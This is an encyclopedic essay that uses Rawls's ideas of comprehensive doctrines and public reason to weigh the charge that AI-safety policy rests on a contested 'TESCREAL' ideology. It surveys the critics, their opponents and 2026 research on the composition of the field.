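# The charge that AI safety worldviews form a comprehensive doctrine

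## What the charge says, and what a comprehensive doctrine is

AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to prevent artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Many of its advocates want governments to guard above all against the possibility that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take away humanity's control over its own future. Critics say this fear belongs to a contested ideology, and that a government must not impose policies built on that ideology on people who reject it. Defenders reply that people of many outlooks share the fear, and that the case for acting on it doesn't depend on any such ideology.

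The charge comes from the left, from the right and from theorists of democracy, who agree on little else. Set out as an argument, it has three premises:

1. Concern about existential risk from AI depends on a particular bundle of ideas, among them longtermism, effective altruism and transhumanism.
2. The bundle is a comprehensive doctrine that reasonable people may reject.
3. Coercive policy that rests on such a doctrine is illegitimate.

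It follows that coercive policy against existential risk from AI is illegitimate, at least where concern about that risk is its only justification. Legitimacy here means the moral standing a law needs before the state may enforce it on people who disagree with it. A policy can lack legitimacy and still be legal, or even wise.

"Comprehensive doctrine" is a term of the American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002), and few of the people who attack AI safety as an ideology use his vocabulary. The three premises restate their argument as separate claims, which a person can accept or reject one at a time. For example, someone might agree that the bundle is a sweeping worldview and still deny that worry about AI depends on it. Rawls also explains in detail why a state would be wrong to enforce a worldview, which the critics tend to take for granted.

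### Existential risk and the bundle

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could recover. The AI scenario that safety advocates discuss most is loss of control, in which developers build systems that outperform people at most tasks, the systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. In other scenarios, people use AI to cause the harm, as when a group uses it to design a pathogen or a government uses it to make its own rule impossible to overthrow. The definition does not specify how likely these outcomes are.

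Critics on the left often call the bundle TESCREAL, an acronym that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made from the names of seven movements and schools of thought:

- Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the present limits of the human body and mind, ageing included.
- Extropianism is an optimistic, libertarian-leaning form of transhumanism that took shape in California in the late 1980s.
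- Singularitarianism is the belief that machines more intelligent than people will bring about an abrupt break in history, the "singularity", and that people should work to make it go well.
- Cosmism, in its modern form, is the hope that humans will merge with their machines, spread through space and remake the universe.
- Rationalism, in this context, is the movement around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the website LessWrong, whose members try to train themselves out of errors in reasoning. It is distinct from the rationalism of Descartes and Leibniz.
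- Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, and it is a major funder of AI safety work.
- Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-term future are among the most important considerations in deciding what to do.

The items differ in kind. Longtermism is a thesis that can be stated in one sentence, while effective altruism and the rationalist community are groups of people with their own conferences, websites and disputes.

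### Comprehensive doctrines and reasonable people

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls described a just society whose citizens all share one moral outlook. He came to think this was a mistake, because a just society gives its members freedom of thought, and they will end up believing different things. In much of his later work, he asks how such people can live under common laws without some imposing their beliefs on the rest.

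Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, called a moral view comprehensive when it includes ideas of what is valuable in human life, ideals of personal character, and the like, which shape much of what a person does. A fully comprehensive doctrine covers all recognised values and virtues in one fairly precise system, while a partially comprehensive doctrine includes only some values and virtues from outside politics and connects them loosely. Rawls thought most people's outlooks are of the looser kind, with "lots of slippage" between their religion or philosophy and their politics. An outlook can therefore be partially comprehensive without having an answer to everything.

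Religions are the obvious examples, but Rawls also counted several secular philosophies as comprehensive doctrines. Utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, is comprehensive because its adherents apply it to everything from personal relations to the law of nations. Marxism is comprehensive too, and so are the liberal philosophies of Immanuel Kant and John Stuart Mill, because Kant's ideal of autonomy and Mill's ideal of individuality apply to a whole life and not just to a constitution. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) treated reflective and rational secular arguments about how people ought to live in the same way as religious ones, and held that neither kind can justify a basic law.

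"Reasonable" has a narrower meaning in these texts than in ordinary speech. According to Rawls, the basic requirement for a reasonable doctrine is that it be compatible with constitutional democracy and its idea of legitimate law. A doctrine can meet this requirement even if it is false or its adherents have little evidence for it. Reasonable citizens regard one another as free and equal, offer one another fair terms of cooperation, and keep to those terms even when doing so is against their interests, provided that others do the same. The second premise concerns only what reasonable citizens reject, so it does not count the objections of someone who would like to abolish elections.

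A doctrine can be reasonable even when trying to enforce it is not. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (2001) gives the example of the old teaching that there is no salvation outside the church, which Pope Boniface VIII proclaimed in 1302. Suppose a believer infers from it that a constitution with religious freedom is unacceptable. Without first disputing the theology, Rawls answers that it is unreasonable to use a power that belongs equally to all citizens to force on them a view about which they are bound to differ. He adds that a person can consistently hold this about a doctrine he or she believes to be true. A critic who makes the charge against AI safety worldviews therefore does not need to refute longtermism, and proving longtermism correct would not answer the charge.

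Self-interest and muddled thinking explain some disagreement, but Rawls argued that careful and honest people are also bound to disagree, because of obstacles he called the burdens of judgment. The evidence on a question is often conflicting and hard to assess. People who agree about which considerations matter still give them different weights. Concepts are vague, so it can be unclear how they apply to hard cases. People's life experiences shape how they weigh evidence and values, and in a large modern society those experiences differ widely. There may also be different kinds of good considerations on both sides of a question, with no agreed way to add them up. Some of these obstacles concern facts as much as values.

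Rawls concluded that people in free societies will always disagree about comprehensive doctrines, which he called the fact of reasonable pluralism. He thought that only the oppressive use of state power could keep a whole population faithful to a single doctrine, and that this was as true of a philosopher's liberalism as of the Christianity of Aquinas or Luther.

### Legitimacy and public reason

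Most people are born into their political society and remain in it until they die, whereas they can leave a church or club whose rules they dislike. Police and courts enforce the society's rules. In a democracy, that coercive power belongs to the citizens collectively, so when a majority passes a law, some citizens are using a shared power on others. Under Rawls's liberal principle of legitimacy, the exercise of political power is proper only when it accords with a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal, may reasonably be expected to endorse.

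The principle rests on what Rawls called the criterion of reciprocity. People who propose terms for everyone must believe that the others, as their free equals, could reasonably agree to those terms without being dominated or manipulated into it. Rawls illustrates this with Michael Servetus, the theologian burned for heresy in Calvin's Geneva in 1553. Servetus could understand why Calvin wanted him dead, but Calvin's reasons were not ones he might have accepted as an equal.

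The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* distinguishes this standard from both actual consent and truth. The standard does not require actual consent, so a law can be legitimate even if many citizens voted against it. The truth of the underlying doctrine is not enough to meet the standard, because reasonable citizens may be unable to see that the doctrine is true. In Rawls's example, Catholics who lose a vote on abortion may go on arguing that the law is wrong while recognising it as binding, so long as officials and reasonable citizens decided the question on reasons of the right sort.

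Public reason requires that basic political decisions have a justification that citizens of differing doctrines can reasonably accept. The justification must appeal to political values, such as those Rawls pointed to in the preamble of the United States Constitution: justice, domestic tranquillity, common defence, general welfare and the blessings of liberty. He also counted the orderly reproduction of society from one generation to the next, reasoning that citizens regard political society as "existing in perpetuity". Equal voting rights count too, but personal autonomy as an ideal of how to live does not, since some religious citizens reasonably reject it.

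Citizens cannot settle policy by values alone; they also need shared ways of establishing facts. Rawls allowed them to use the methods and knowledge of common sense, and the procedures and conclusions of science "when these are not controversial". He never explained when science is controversial, a gap that *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason* addresses. This gap matters a good deal when the science consists of forecasts about machines that do not yet exist.

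The requirement applies only to judges, officials and candidates for office, and to citizens when they vote on fundamental questions. It leaves universities, churches and newspapers free to argue as they please. It is a moral duty rather than a legal one, since a legal duty would violate freedom of speech. Rawls (2005), in *Political Liberalism*, confined it to constitutional essentials, such as which rights a written constitution should contain, and to matters of basic justice, such as the main principles for distributing income and wealth. On other legislation, he let citizens and their representatives vote according to their comprehensive views.

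Some philosophers who accept public reason question that last restriction. Some doubt that anyone can draw the line, because almost everything a government does affects somebody's rights or resources. Others ask why the requirement should not apply wherever citizens exercise power over one another. This dispute matters for the third premise, which covers coercive policy in general. Rawls's version supports that premise only for AI policies that touch constitutional essentials or basic justice. A critic needs the broader reading to extend it to, say, a routine reporting rule for AI companies.

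### A Sabbath law, and the proviso

Suppose a legislature is considering a bill to close shops on Sundays. Its sponsor argues from scripture that God commanded a day of rest, so the shops must close. A devout Christian may find this conclusive. A Jewish shopkeeper who observes the Sabbath on Saturday, or an atheist, can follow the argument but has no reason to accept it. If the sponsor offers no other argument, the law fails the test of public reason, even if God did give the command.

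Then the sponsor makes a second case for the bill, without changing its wording. Shop workers have little bargaining power, employers can press them to work seven days a week, and a common day off lets families spend time together. Nobody needs a view about God to weigh these reasons. The atheist may still think lost wages and inconvenience outweigh them, and may vote no. But if the bill passes, the atheist has lost an argument whose terms he or she could accept, and the law is binding.

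The sponsor does not have to take back the appeal to scripture. Rawls allowed citizens to bring their comprehensive doctrines into political debate at any time, provided that in due course they also give public reasons sufficient to support what they propose. He called this condition the proviso. It matters to the dispute about AI because some people who promote safety policy do hold one or more of the seven views.

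The requirement that reasons be "sufficient" is hard to meet. Workers' need for rest supports a day off, but it does not by itself favour Sunday over Tuesday. The sponsor could add that schools already close on Sundays. Neither reason supports a clause banning amateur football on Sunday afternoons, which only scripture would support. A single bill can therefore contain some provisions that meet the proviso and others that do not.

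Rawls held that no rule fixed in advance could settle whether the public reasons must come on the same day or may come later, or who must supply them. Citizens have to satisfy the proviso in good faith and use good sense. He thought the abolitionists and the leaders of the civil rights movement had satisfied it, however religious their language, because their doctrines supported basic constitutional values and they said so.

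Even a dispute about religion can be argued mostly in public reasons. In Virginia in 1784 and 1785, Patrick Henry proposed public support for teachers of Christianity, and James Madison opposed him. As Rawls reads the debate, Henry argued that Christian knowledge restrained vice and kept the peace, not that it was good in itself. Madison replied that civil order did not need an established church, and he could point to Pennsylvania, which prospered without one. Both men were arguing about what would serve ends they shared. Public reason limits the kind of argument citizens use but not the conclusion they reach, so two people can both honour it and vote on opposite sides.

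### Consensus and truce

Citizens who disagree about religion and philosophy still need some political principles in common. Rawls hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles, each from within a different doctrine. *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* describes a model case with three citizens. The first is a religious believer whose faith itself teaches toleration. The second is a follower of Kant or Mill who derives the same liberties from that philosophy. The third has no overall system but finds that political values normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

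This is different from a truce, or what Rawls calls a modus vivendi, which is like a treaty that rival states keep only while it serves their interests. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century both held that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Where they tolerated each other, they did so because neither could win. To tell the two situations apart, Rawls proposed asking what would happen if one group became dominant. In a town where Saturday-keepers and Sunday-keepers have agreed to leave shop hours alone, the agreement is a truce if each group would close the shops on its own holy day as soon as it had the votes. But if both think it wrong to enforce a holy day by law, the agreement will last even when one group wins a majority.

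Rawls was unsure whether utilitarians could belong to such a consensus. If the aim is the greatest total welfare, restricting some people's basic liberties might turn out to be the best way to reach it. He hoped utilitarians could revise or interpret their theory to support a constitutional regime anyway. His doubt is somewhat relevant to the bundle because effective altruism and longtermism draw heavily on utilitarian ideas, although a person can hold either without being a utilitarian.

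Comprehensiveness may be the wrong test. In *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political*, the philosopher Gerald Gaus argued that what should count is whether reasonable people dispute a belief. He pointed out that Rawls defines comprehensiveness by how much of life a view covers, and that a belief can cover very little and still be one that a reasonable citizen rejects. Gaus's examples include the beliefs that God exists and that hard workers deserve more than people who do not work hard. Many people hold one of these beliefs without holding a wider system of beliefs. Yet a citizen who reasonably rejects the belief has the same complaint against a constitution founded on it as against one founded on a whole theology.

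A critic of AI safety who followed Gaus could drop the claim that the bundle is a comprehensive doctrine. The critic would only need to find one belief that a policy depends on and that reasonable people reject, such as the belief that it would be a great loss if people who might have lived ten thousand years from now never came to exist. This makes the second premise much easier to defend. But Gaus also held that reasonable people disagree about most of politics, except for a few highly abstract points, so a critic who relies on such disagreement to reject AI policy would have to explain why it does not also rule out a great deal of ordinary legislation.

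## The TESCREAL critique and the replies to it

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who named the bundle, make the fullest argument for the first premise, that concern about existential risk from AI depends on the bundle. Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Torres belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019, according to Torres's *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), and published widely on existential risk before turning against the movement. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the journal First Monday in 2024, they ask why so many companies treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can match people at almost any mental task, as something that obviously ought to exist.

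*The TESCREAL Bundle* draws on the writings of leading figures in the push for AGI, journalists' reports on the money and projects that connect organisations, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism, according to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the same name for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The paper concludes that a set of ideologies drives the race to build AGI, and that many of the people who warn about AGI share those ideologies with the people rushing to build it.

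### Descent from eugenics

Eugenics was the project of improving the human stock by controlling who had children. Gebru and Torres trace a first wave from Francis Galton to its decline in the 1970s. Its supporters encouraged people with traits they valued to have more children, and tried to stop people they judged "unfit" from having any. A second wave followed in the 1990s, when genetic engineering raised the prospect of altering people within a single generation.

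Transhumanism connects the two waves. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word in 1957, was also a president of the British Eugenics Society, as Globaia mentions in its online digest of the paper. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a live event, Gebru and Torres call the link to eugenics "direct" and describe transhumanism as "liberal eugenics", a term for improvements chosen by individuals rather than imposed by the state. They include the other six ideologies because those have ties to transhumanism.

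They also argue that the old attitudes survived along with the word. Jaiswal reports that they quote discriminatory remarks by prominent figures, point to support for Charles Murray, an American political scientist notorious for his writing on race and intelligence, and trace the community's preoccupation with IQ back to first-wave eugenicists. The survival of these attitudes matters more to their case than Huxley does, because if people who rank human beings by intelligence set out to build a supremely intelligent machine, the ranking may shape what they build and whose complaints they listen to.

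The usual reply is that the critique commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging whether an idea is true by where it came from. Galton also introduced the idea of correlation to statistics, and a hospital that correlates doses with recoveries is not practising eugenics. Similarly, Huxley's presidency is not evidence about whether an AI system could escape its developers' control.

Gebru and Torres can answer that they use the history to explain present conduct, not to refute a forecast. A claim's origins can also affect how much to trust it. Someone who has only an expert's word for a claim has good reason to ask how the expert came to believe it, and for years the claims about superintelligent machines came from a small group of people arguing about systems that did not exist. That reason is weaker where outsiders can check the evidence themselves.

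Where an idea comes from has even less bearing on legitimacy. A Sunday closing law originates in scripture whatever its sponsor argues, but on Rawls's account it can still be legitimate if there are sufficient public reasons for it.

### People, money and institutions

The overlap in people is easier to document than the descent. Gebru and Torres place Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk under several of the seven headings. They list eight current and former billionaires as subscribing to the ideologies or the accompanying vision of the future, including the investor Peter Thiel, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and they put the group's total contributions in the tens of billions of dollars. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page that accompanies the paper, highlights a single gift of $665 million to the Future of Life Institute,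 the nonprofit that published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how such a network holds together in *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* (2023). An epistemic community is a group of specialists who share values and knowledge and agree on what counts as good evidence. Ahmed and colleagues examined four places where the AI safety community recruits members and produces its claims: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They found that ideas from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk were foundational, and that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforced each other.

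*Whose Safety?* (2026), which Silva wrote with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society, draws on that study to describe a dynamic but insular world that grew up mainly outside universities, with its own vocabulary and overlapping funders. A researcher can learn from forums and competitions how a community reproduces itself, but not how many of its members hold each belief, let alone whether the beliefs are false.

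Its concerns have reached governments. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) review the tacit assumptions behind talk of existential risk from AI. They note that a speech to the European Parliament echoed a public warning about the "risk of extinction from AI". A year later, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a prominent voice on existential risk, was chairing a working group on the European Commission's code of practice for AI.

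The writer Ozy Brennan accepts much of this but disputes what it shows. Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* compares two men Gebru and Torres place in the bundle. Yudkowsky thinks that, with present knowledge, nobody can build AGI without wiping out humanity, and he wants AI research to stop indefinitely. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that people who delay it have blood on their hands. Yet they can argue with each other because they share assumptions: human minds are not unique, the future will get very strange very soon, AI will do much to determine it, and minds descended from ours should spread across the stars.

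Brennan likens this to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant. The peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections, free criticism of rulers and equal laws, and would need the term "liberal democracy" to make sense of their quarrels. But the peasant would be wrong to infer that the two parties shared a programme. Brennan thinks Torres makes this mistake by treating anyone who holds one of the seven views as holding them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism.

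Gebru and Torres anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledge that people working on AGI may not realise how close they are to these views, and claim only that the ideologies drive the race "even though not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI subscribes" to them. This is a fair answer to the complaint that they attribute these views to everyone in the industry. But it also means that a critic of AI safety can't infer from an advocate's job or friends that the advocate holds these views, and so can't dismiss the advocate on that basis.

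In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), James Hughes and Eli Sennesh made a harsher objection to the early versions of the critique. Hughes is a left-wing transhumanist, so he was defending his own position. He and Sennesh argued that the critics combine philosophies whose tenets conflict and then treat them as the programme of a powerful few, as conspiracy theorists do.

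The comparison to conspiracy theorists, who have to suppose a secret plan, is mostly unfair because Gebru and Torres rely largely on what these people published under their own names. Torres (2023) points out in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Andreessen's Twitter profile included the word "TESCREAList" for a while, perhaps as a joke.

Some of Torres's later writing is more vulnerable to the objection. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) attributes the sudden prominence of AI safety that September to "what appears to be a coordinated effort" by people in the movement to publicise the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. They may have coordinated, but supporters of any cause will publicise a resignation that helps it. Brennan makes the same point about Torres's earlier complaints that these groups raise funds, court influential people and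 coach members on talking to journalists.

### Utopia and apocalypse

Gebru and Torres put Andreessen and Yudkowsky in one movement, even though Andreessen is an accelerationist, someone who wants AI developed as fast as possible because he thinks delay does more harm than good. They think the two camps want the same future and disagree about how to reach it. On DAIR's page, Torres describes the accelerationists' and effective altruists' visions of the future as "more or less identical".

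The reasoning is that a machine powerful enough to abolish disease, poverty and death would also be powerful enough to kill everyone. People who picture AGI this way therefore think it could bring either paradise or doom, which Gebru and Torres call "two sides of the same coin". Whether they urge speed or caution depends on how likely they think doom is and how hard they think it would be to avoid. Gebru and Torres add that some of the best-known people who warn of doom still think the possible benefits are worth the risk.

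In the September essay, Torres uses this picture to explain where AI safety came from. Early members of the movement hoped to remake humanity, settle the universe and run vast numbers of digital minds on enormous computers. They needed very powerful technologies to do it, but soon saw that the same technologies might destroy everyone. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed a moratorium on whole fields of research to avoid that danger. A permanent ban would have ruled out the future these people wanted, so they set out to make the technologies safe enough to build. On Torres's account, AI safety began as a field when Yudkowsky and others focused this effort on superintelligent AI.

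Torres argues that this history is built into the vocabulary. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and Torres reads it as covering any event that would prevent a future full of digital posthumans. On this reading, never building superintelligence would be an existential catastrophe. If "alignment" means ensuring that superintelligence does not cause an existential catastrophe, an aligned AI is one that brings about this posthuman utopia. Torres calls the field's ultimate aims, "as traditionally conceived", broadly pro-extinctionist, because posthumans would take our place.

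This point has some merit. The term covers more than extinction, and people can disagree about what counts as a drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Suppose humanity lives comfortably on Earth for another million years and never builds a superintelligent machine. Someone who hoped to fill the galaxy with minds might call that a catastrophe, while many others would call it a triumph. They disagree about what is valuable in human life, which is what Rawls meant comprehensive doctrines to cover. The point doesn't extend to extinction, because people can object to everyone's death without wanting a posthuman future.

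Torres's account of alignment is less convincing because it holds only for people who have adopted Bostrom's definition, as Torres reads it, and many who use the word have not. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, define alignment as the degree to which an AI system does what we want, and note that people dispute what "what we want" means. By that definition, an engineer who stops a chatbot from inventing refund policies has improved its alignment without advancing the colonisation of space.

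Better evidence for a posthuman goal comes from some of the people building AI. In October 2026 Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and then hands over control, so many readers took him to mean that humanity's job is to start up its replacement. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres 2026) opens with the post. The post suggests what Musk may want, but it is weak evidence about people who hope that nobody builds superintelligence.

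*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the genealogical method to the critics. They accuse the movement of millenarianism, the expectation that history is about to end in paradise, and the post traces this accusation to a narrow strand of theological and ideological debate in the early and middle twentieth century. Even if the post is right about where the accusation came from, it would be a genetic fallacy to conclude that the accusation is false.

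### Systems that nobody can test

Gebru and Torres's engineering argument does not depend on this history. Engineers who test a bridge or a pacemaker start from a specification of what it is for, who will use it and under what conditions. They use this to work out how it might fail, then test for those failures. AGI has no such specification. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* collects rival definitions, including the one in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Nobody could write or run all the tests needed to cover "most work".

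Gebru and Torres therefore call systems of this kind "unscoped and thus unsafe", including the general-purpose models that companies already sell as steps towards AGI. Developers train these models on datasets too large to document properly, which makes their failures even harder to foresee. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems with defined tasks instead. They also accuse companies of co-opting safety, meaning that a firm can present itself as humanity's guardian against a future AGI while evading responsibility for harm its products do now.

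Others have given similar advice without relying on the argument about eugenics. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a position paper, calls on researchers to set specific engineering and social goals, pursue several worthwhile approaches at once, and include more disciplines and communities in choosing goals and approaches. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives safety as a major reason why institutions still mostly use simple statistical methods for consequential predictions, such as those about crime or child maltreatment. The more complex a model is, the harder it is to anticipate every condition in which people will use it.

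The same essay describes a case that complicates Gebru and Torres's argument. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had one narrow task and looked accurate in internal tests, but it did much worse in hospitals. A defined scope makes proper testing possible but doesn't guarantee it. Developers can also test a general model for a particular danger, such as whether it helps a novice make a biological weapon, without listing everything else it might do. Gebru and Torres could correctly reply that passing the weapons test gives no information about a tenant-screening service that someone builds on the same model next month.

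If nobody can test AGI adequately, that is a reason to restrain the companies building it. This argument has no premise about posthumans or the far future, so a safety advocate could put it to a legislature unchanged, and it would count as a public reason in Rawls's sense. In this respect, the engineering part of the paper undermines the first premise of the charge.

The claim that ideology drives the race is harder to establish. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* offers money as a simpler explanation. The institute, which studies the power of technology companies, cites a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. A company could pursue that goal without employing any transhumanists.

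In *TESCREAL*, an entry in a reference work, Torres emphasizes the founders, asking who started companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and why. Ideology may well explain why these firms pursued general intelligence before anyone could see a profit in it, and the many others that joined them may have done so for profit. But Gebru and Torres have already accepted that many participants do not hold the ideology. To show that it still drives the race, they would need evidence that the race would slow without it.

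### The critique in 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the critique had spread well beyond the academic left, and its target had broadened. In a social media post that September, which Torres reproduces in the essay on AI safety, Torres described TESCREAL as "just a name for the Silicon Valley worldview" and a TESCREAList as anyone who accepts that worldview. This definition is much looser than a bundle of seven ideologies with a documented shared history, and it is harder to apply to someone who fears AI and dislikes Silicon Valley.

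Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, drops the acronym where it puts people off. Drawing on an essay Torres wrote for sceptics of the term, she points out that other writers have described much the same thing under other names. The science writer Adam Becker calls it "the ideology of technological salvation" and the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff calls it "The Mindset". The similarity of these descriptions lends the critique some support. However, Brennan could accept all of them, because Brennan thinks the label refers to a recurring set of assumptions.

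Maréchal herself calls it a cult. She says its believers expect an all-knowing machine that will solve every human problem, hope to merge their minds with it, and think they have a moral duty to build it as quickly as possible. She pairs the cult with the Dark Enlightenment, an anti-democratic current of thought, and calls the combination technofascism. Musk is her leading example, and she complains that politicians treat the believers' forecasts as settled fact. She mainly attacks the people building AI and the governments that defer to them. A reader could accept her whole essay and want stricter AI laws as a result.

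Sammons (2026), in *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith*, makes a similar complaint from the other end of politics. Writing in a conservative Catholic magazine, he calls TESCREAL a new religion and "an ape of Catholicism". Wallens (2026), in *Red Lines*, published by a research network on reactionary politics, argues that technology leaders' warnings of a rogue AI conceal reactionary aims. Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, hopes to turn the attention into influence and announces plans for an anti-TESCREAL institute that might sway progressives entering Congress after the midterm elections. Both a Catholic traditionalist and a left-wing researcher reject the bundle, which supports the charge's second premise, that reasonable people may reject it, but has no bearing on the first.

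*Whose Safety?*, which appeared in November, contains the most substantial new evidence. Silva and Oduro collected the papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, and used language models to sort 69,290 titles and abstracts by subject. The number of safety papers rose from 34 (0.5 per cent of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4 per cent) in 2025, when it exceeded the number of ethics papers for the first time. About 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro say the omission is not an accident, and connect it to the lineage that Gebru and Torres traced.

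These figures depend heavily on the definitions. A mention of catastrophic risk alone did not count as a mention of harm to people, so a paper about preventing human extinction could be counted among the 89 per cent that mentioned none. The models also had instructions to classify work on social bias in language models as ethics unless the paper treated it mainly as a problem of frontier safety, the safety of the most capable systems. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this makes part of their result true by construction, and they add other measures to avoid the problem. One of these, the number of safety papers that mention race, has the same weakness, because the sorting had already removed most of the papers likely to mention it.

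Another measure is more convincing. Of the 254 papers in either field that focused on race, only three described the harm in the vocabulary of safety. The rest include studies in which a safety measure, such as a filter for toxic language, had harmed speakers of African American English. This is a blind spot, but the study was not designed to test whether eugenics explains it. The counts would be much the same if the two fields had simply divided the work, with one taking bias and the other taking loss of control.

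Only 28 papers, or 1.3 per cent of the safety total, studied AI control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Nearly three quarters of safety papers dealt with interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Some of this work may help prevent catastrophe, and researchers publish a good deal outside conferences. Even so, the figures are awkward for the critics, because a field driven by an apocalyptic creed might be expected to write more about catastrophe.

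### Concept and conception

Bristow and colleagues offer a way to keep what is right in the critique without rejecting AI safety as a whole. They borrow a distinction from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Nearly everyone shares the concept of justice, a general, rather vague idea, but people hold different conceptions of it, which are worked-out views of what justice requires. They apply the distinction to AI safety, where the concept is that AI should not do serious harm. The views that Gebru and Torres attack belong to one conception, which includes a stance on the place of AGI in human history and on whether AGI is desirable. Someone can reject that conception and work out a better one.

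The critics can fairly answer that one conception of safety currently has the power. Silva and Oduro looked at the frameworks in which leading developers state what would make them hold back a model. These mostly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for racial discrimination, although NVIDIA's and Cohere's do address discriminatory outcomes. A broader conception of safety is available in principle, but that does not help a Black job applicant whom an automated system wrongly rejects.

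Bristow and colleagues concede that talk of existential risk serves technology companies, and they leave open how far objectionable ideologies have shaped the field. But given their distinction, critics have to show which parts of the agenda reflect those ideologies.

### Ancestry, membership and dependence

Much of the dispute comes from conflating three claims about how the bundle and AI safety are connected. One is common ancestry, the historical claim that the people who founded the field of AI safety held ideas from the bundle. Torres makes a good case for it, since Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" and Yudkowsky did much to make alignment a subject of study. The case for a longer lineage, from Galton through Huxley, is weaker because it assumes that transhumanism passed their attitudes on to movements that also had other sources.

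The claim of common membership is that people who now work on AI safety, or fund it, also hold views from the TESCREAL bundle. The evidence is strong for some leading thinkers and funders and thin for everyone else. Where the claim is true, it is a reason to ask who decides which dangers count and to want other people involved in the decision, but a warning can be correct even if everyone who gives it shares these views.

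The first premise of the charge requires logical dependence, meaning that the case for acting against existential risk fails without the bundle. Neither ancestry nor membership can establish this. One can test it by removing a belief and checking whether the conclusion still follows. Two people in the critics' own writings have in effect done so. Joy called for a moratorium in 2000, and Torres presents Joy's proposal as the option that the movement refused. Torres rejects the whole bundle but, as Brennan points out, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and has written that a global catastrophe is almost certain at the present rate of technological development.

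Some narrower claims may still depend on the wider worldview. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once humanity is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Silva and Oduro quote the remark as typical of the field's priorities. A person can agree that extinction is worth preventing without ranking it above present dangers. A government that cut its work on discrimination to pay for work on preventing extinction would have to justify that ranking as well as its concern about extinction.

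## The charge from the US administration and technology investors

Gebru and Torres place Marc Andreessen in the bundle, but in 2023 he accused people who fear AI of being driven by bad ideas. In his June essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) called the fear a moral panic. He wrote that people own and control AI as they do any other technology, and that it would not "spring to life" and murder anyone. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he divided the people behind the panic into "Baptists", who preach it, and "Bootleggers", who take advantage of it. The names come from an economists' parable about bans on selling alcohol, which preachers supported on principle and smugglers welcomed because they could charge more.

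Andreessen went further that October in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. 404 Media reported that he wrote that impeding AI is "a form of murder", because AI could save lives. He also listed the enemies of progress, which he said were bad ideas rather than bad people. "Existential risk" came first on the list, which also included sustainability, trust and safety, tech ethics and risk management, but not effective altruism. Fortune (2023) read the manifesto as a political and economic tract defending infinite growth and libertarian capitalism. Andreessen now sits on President Trump's science council.

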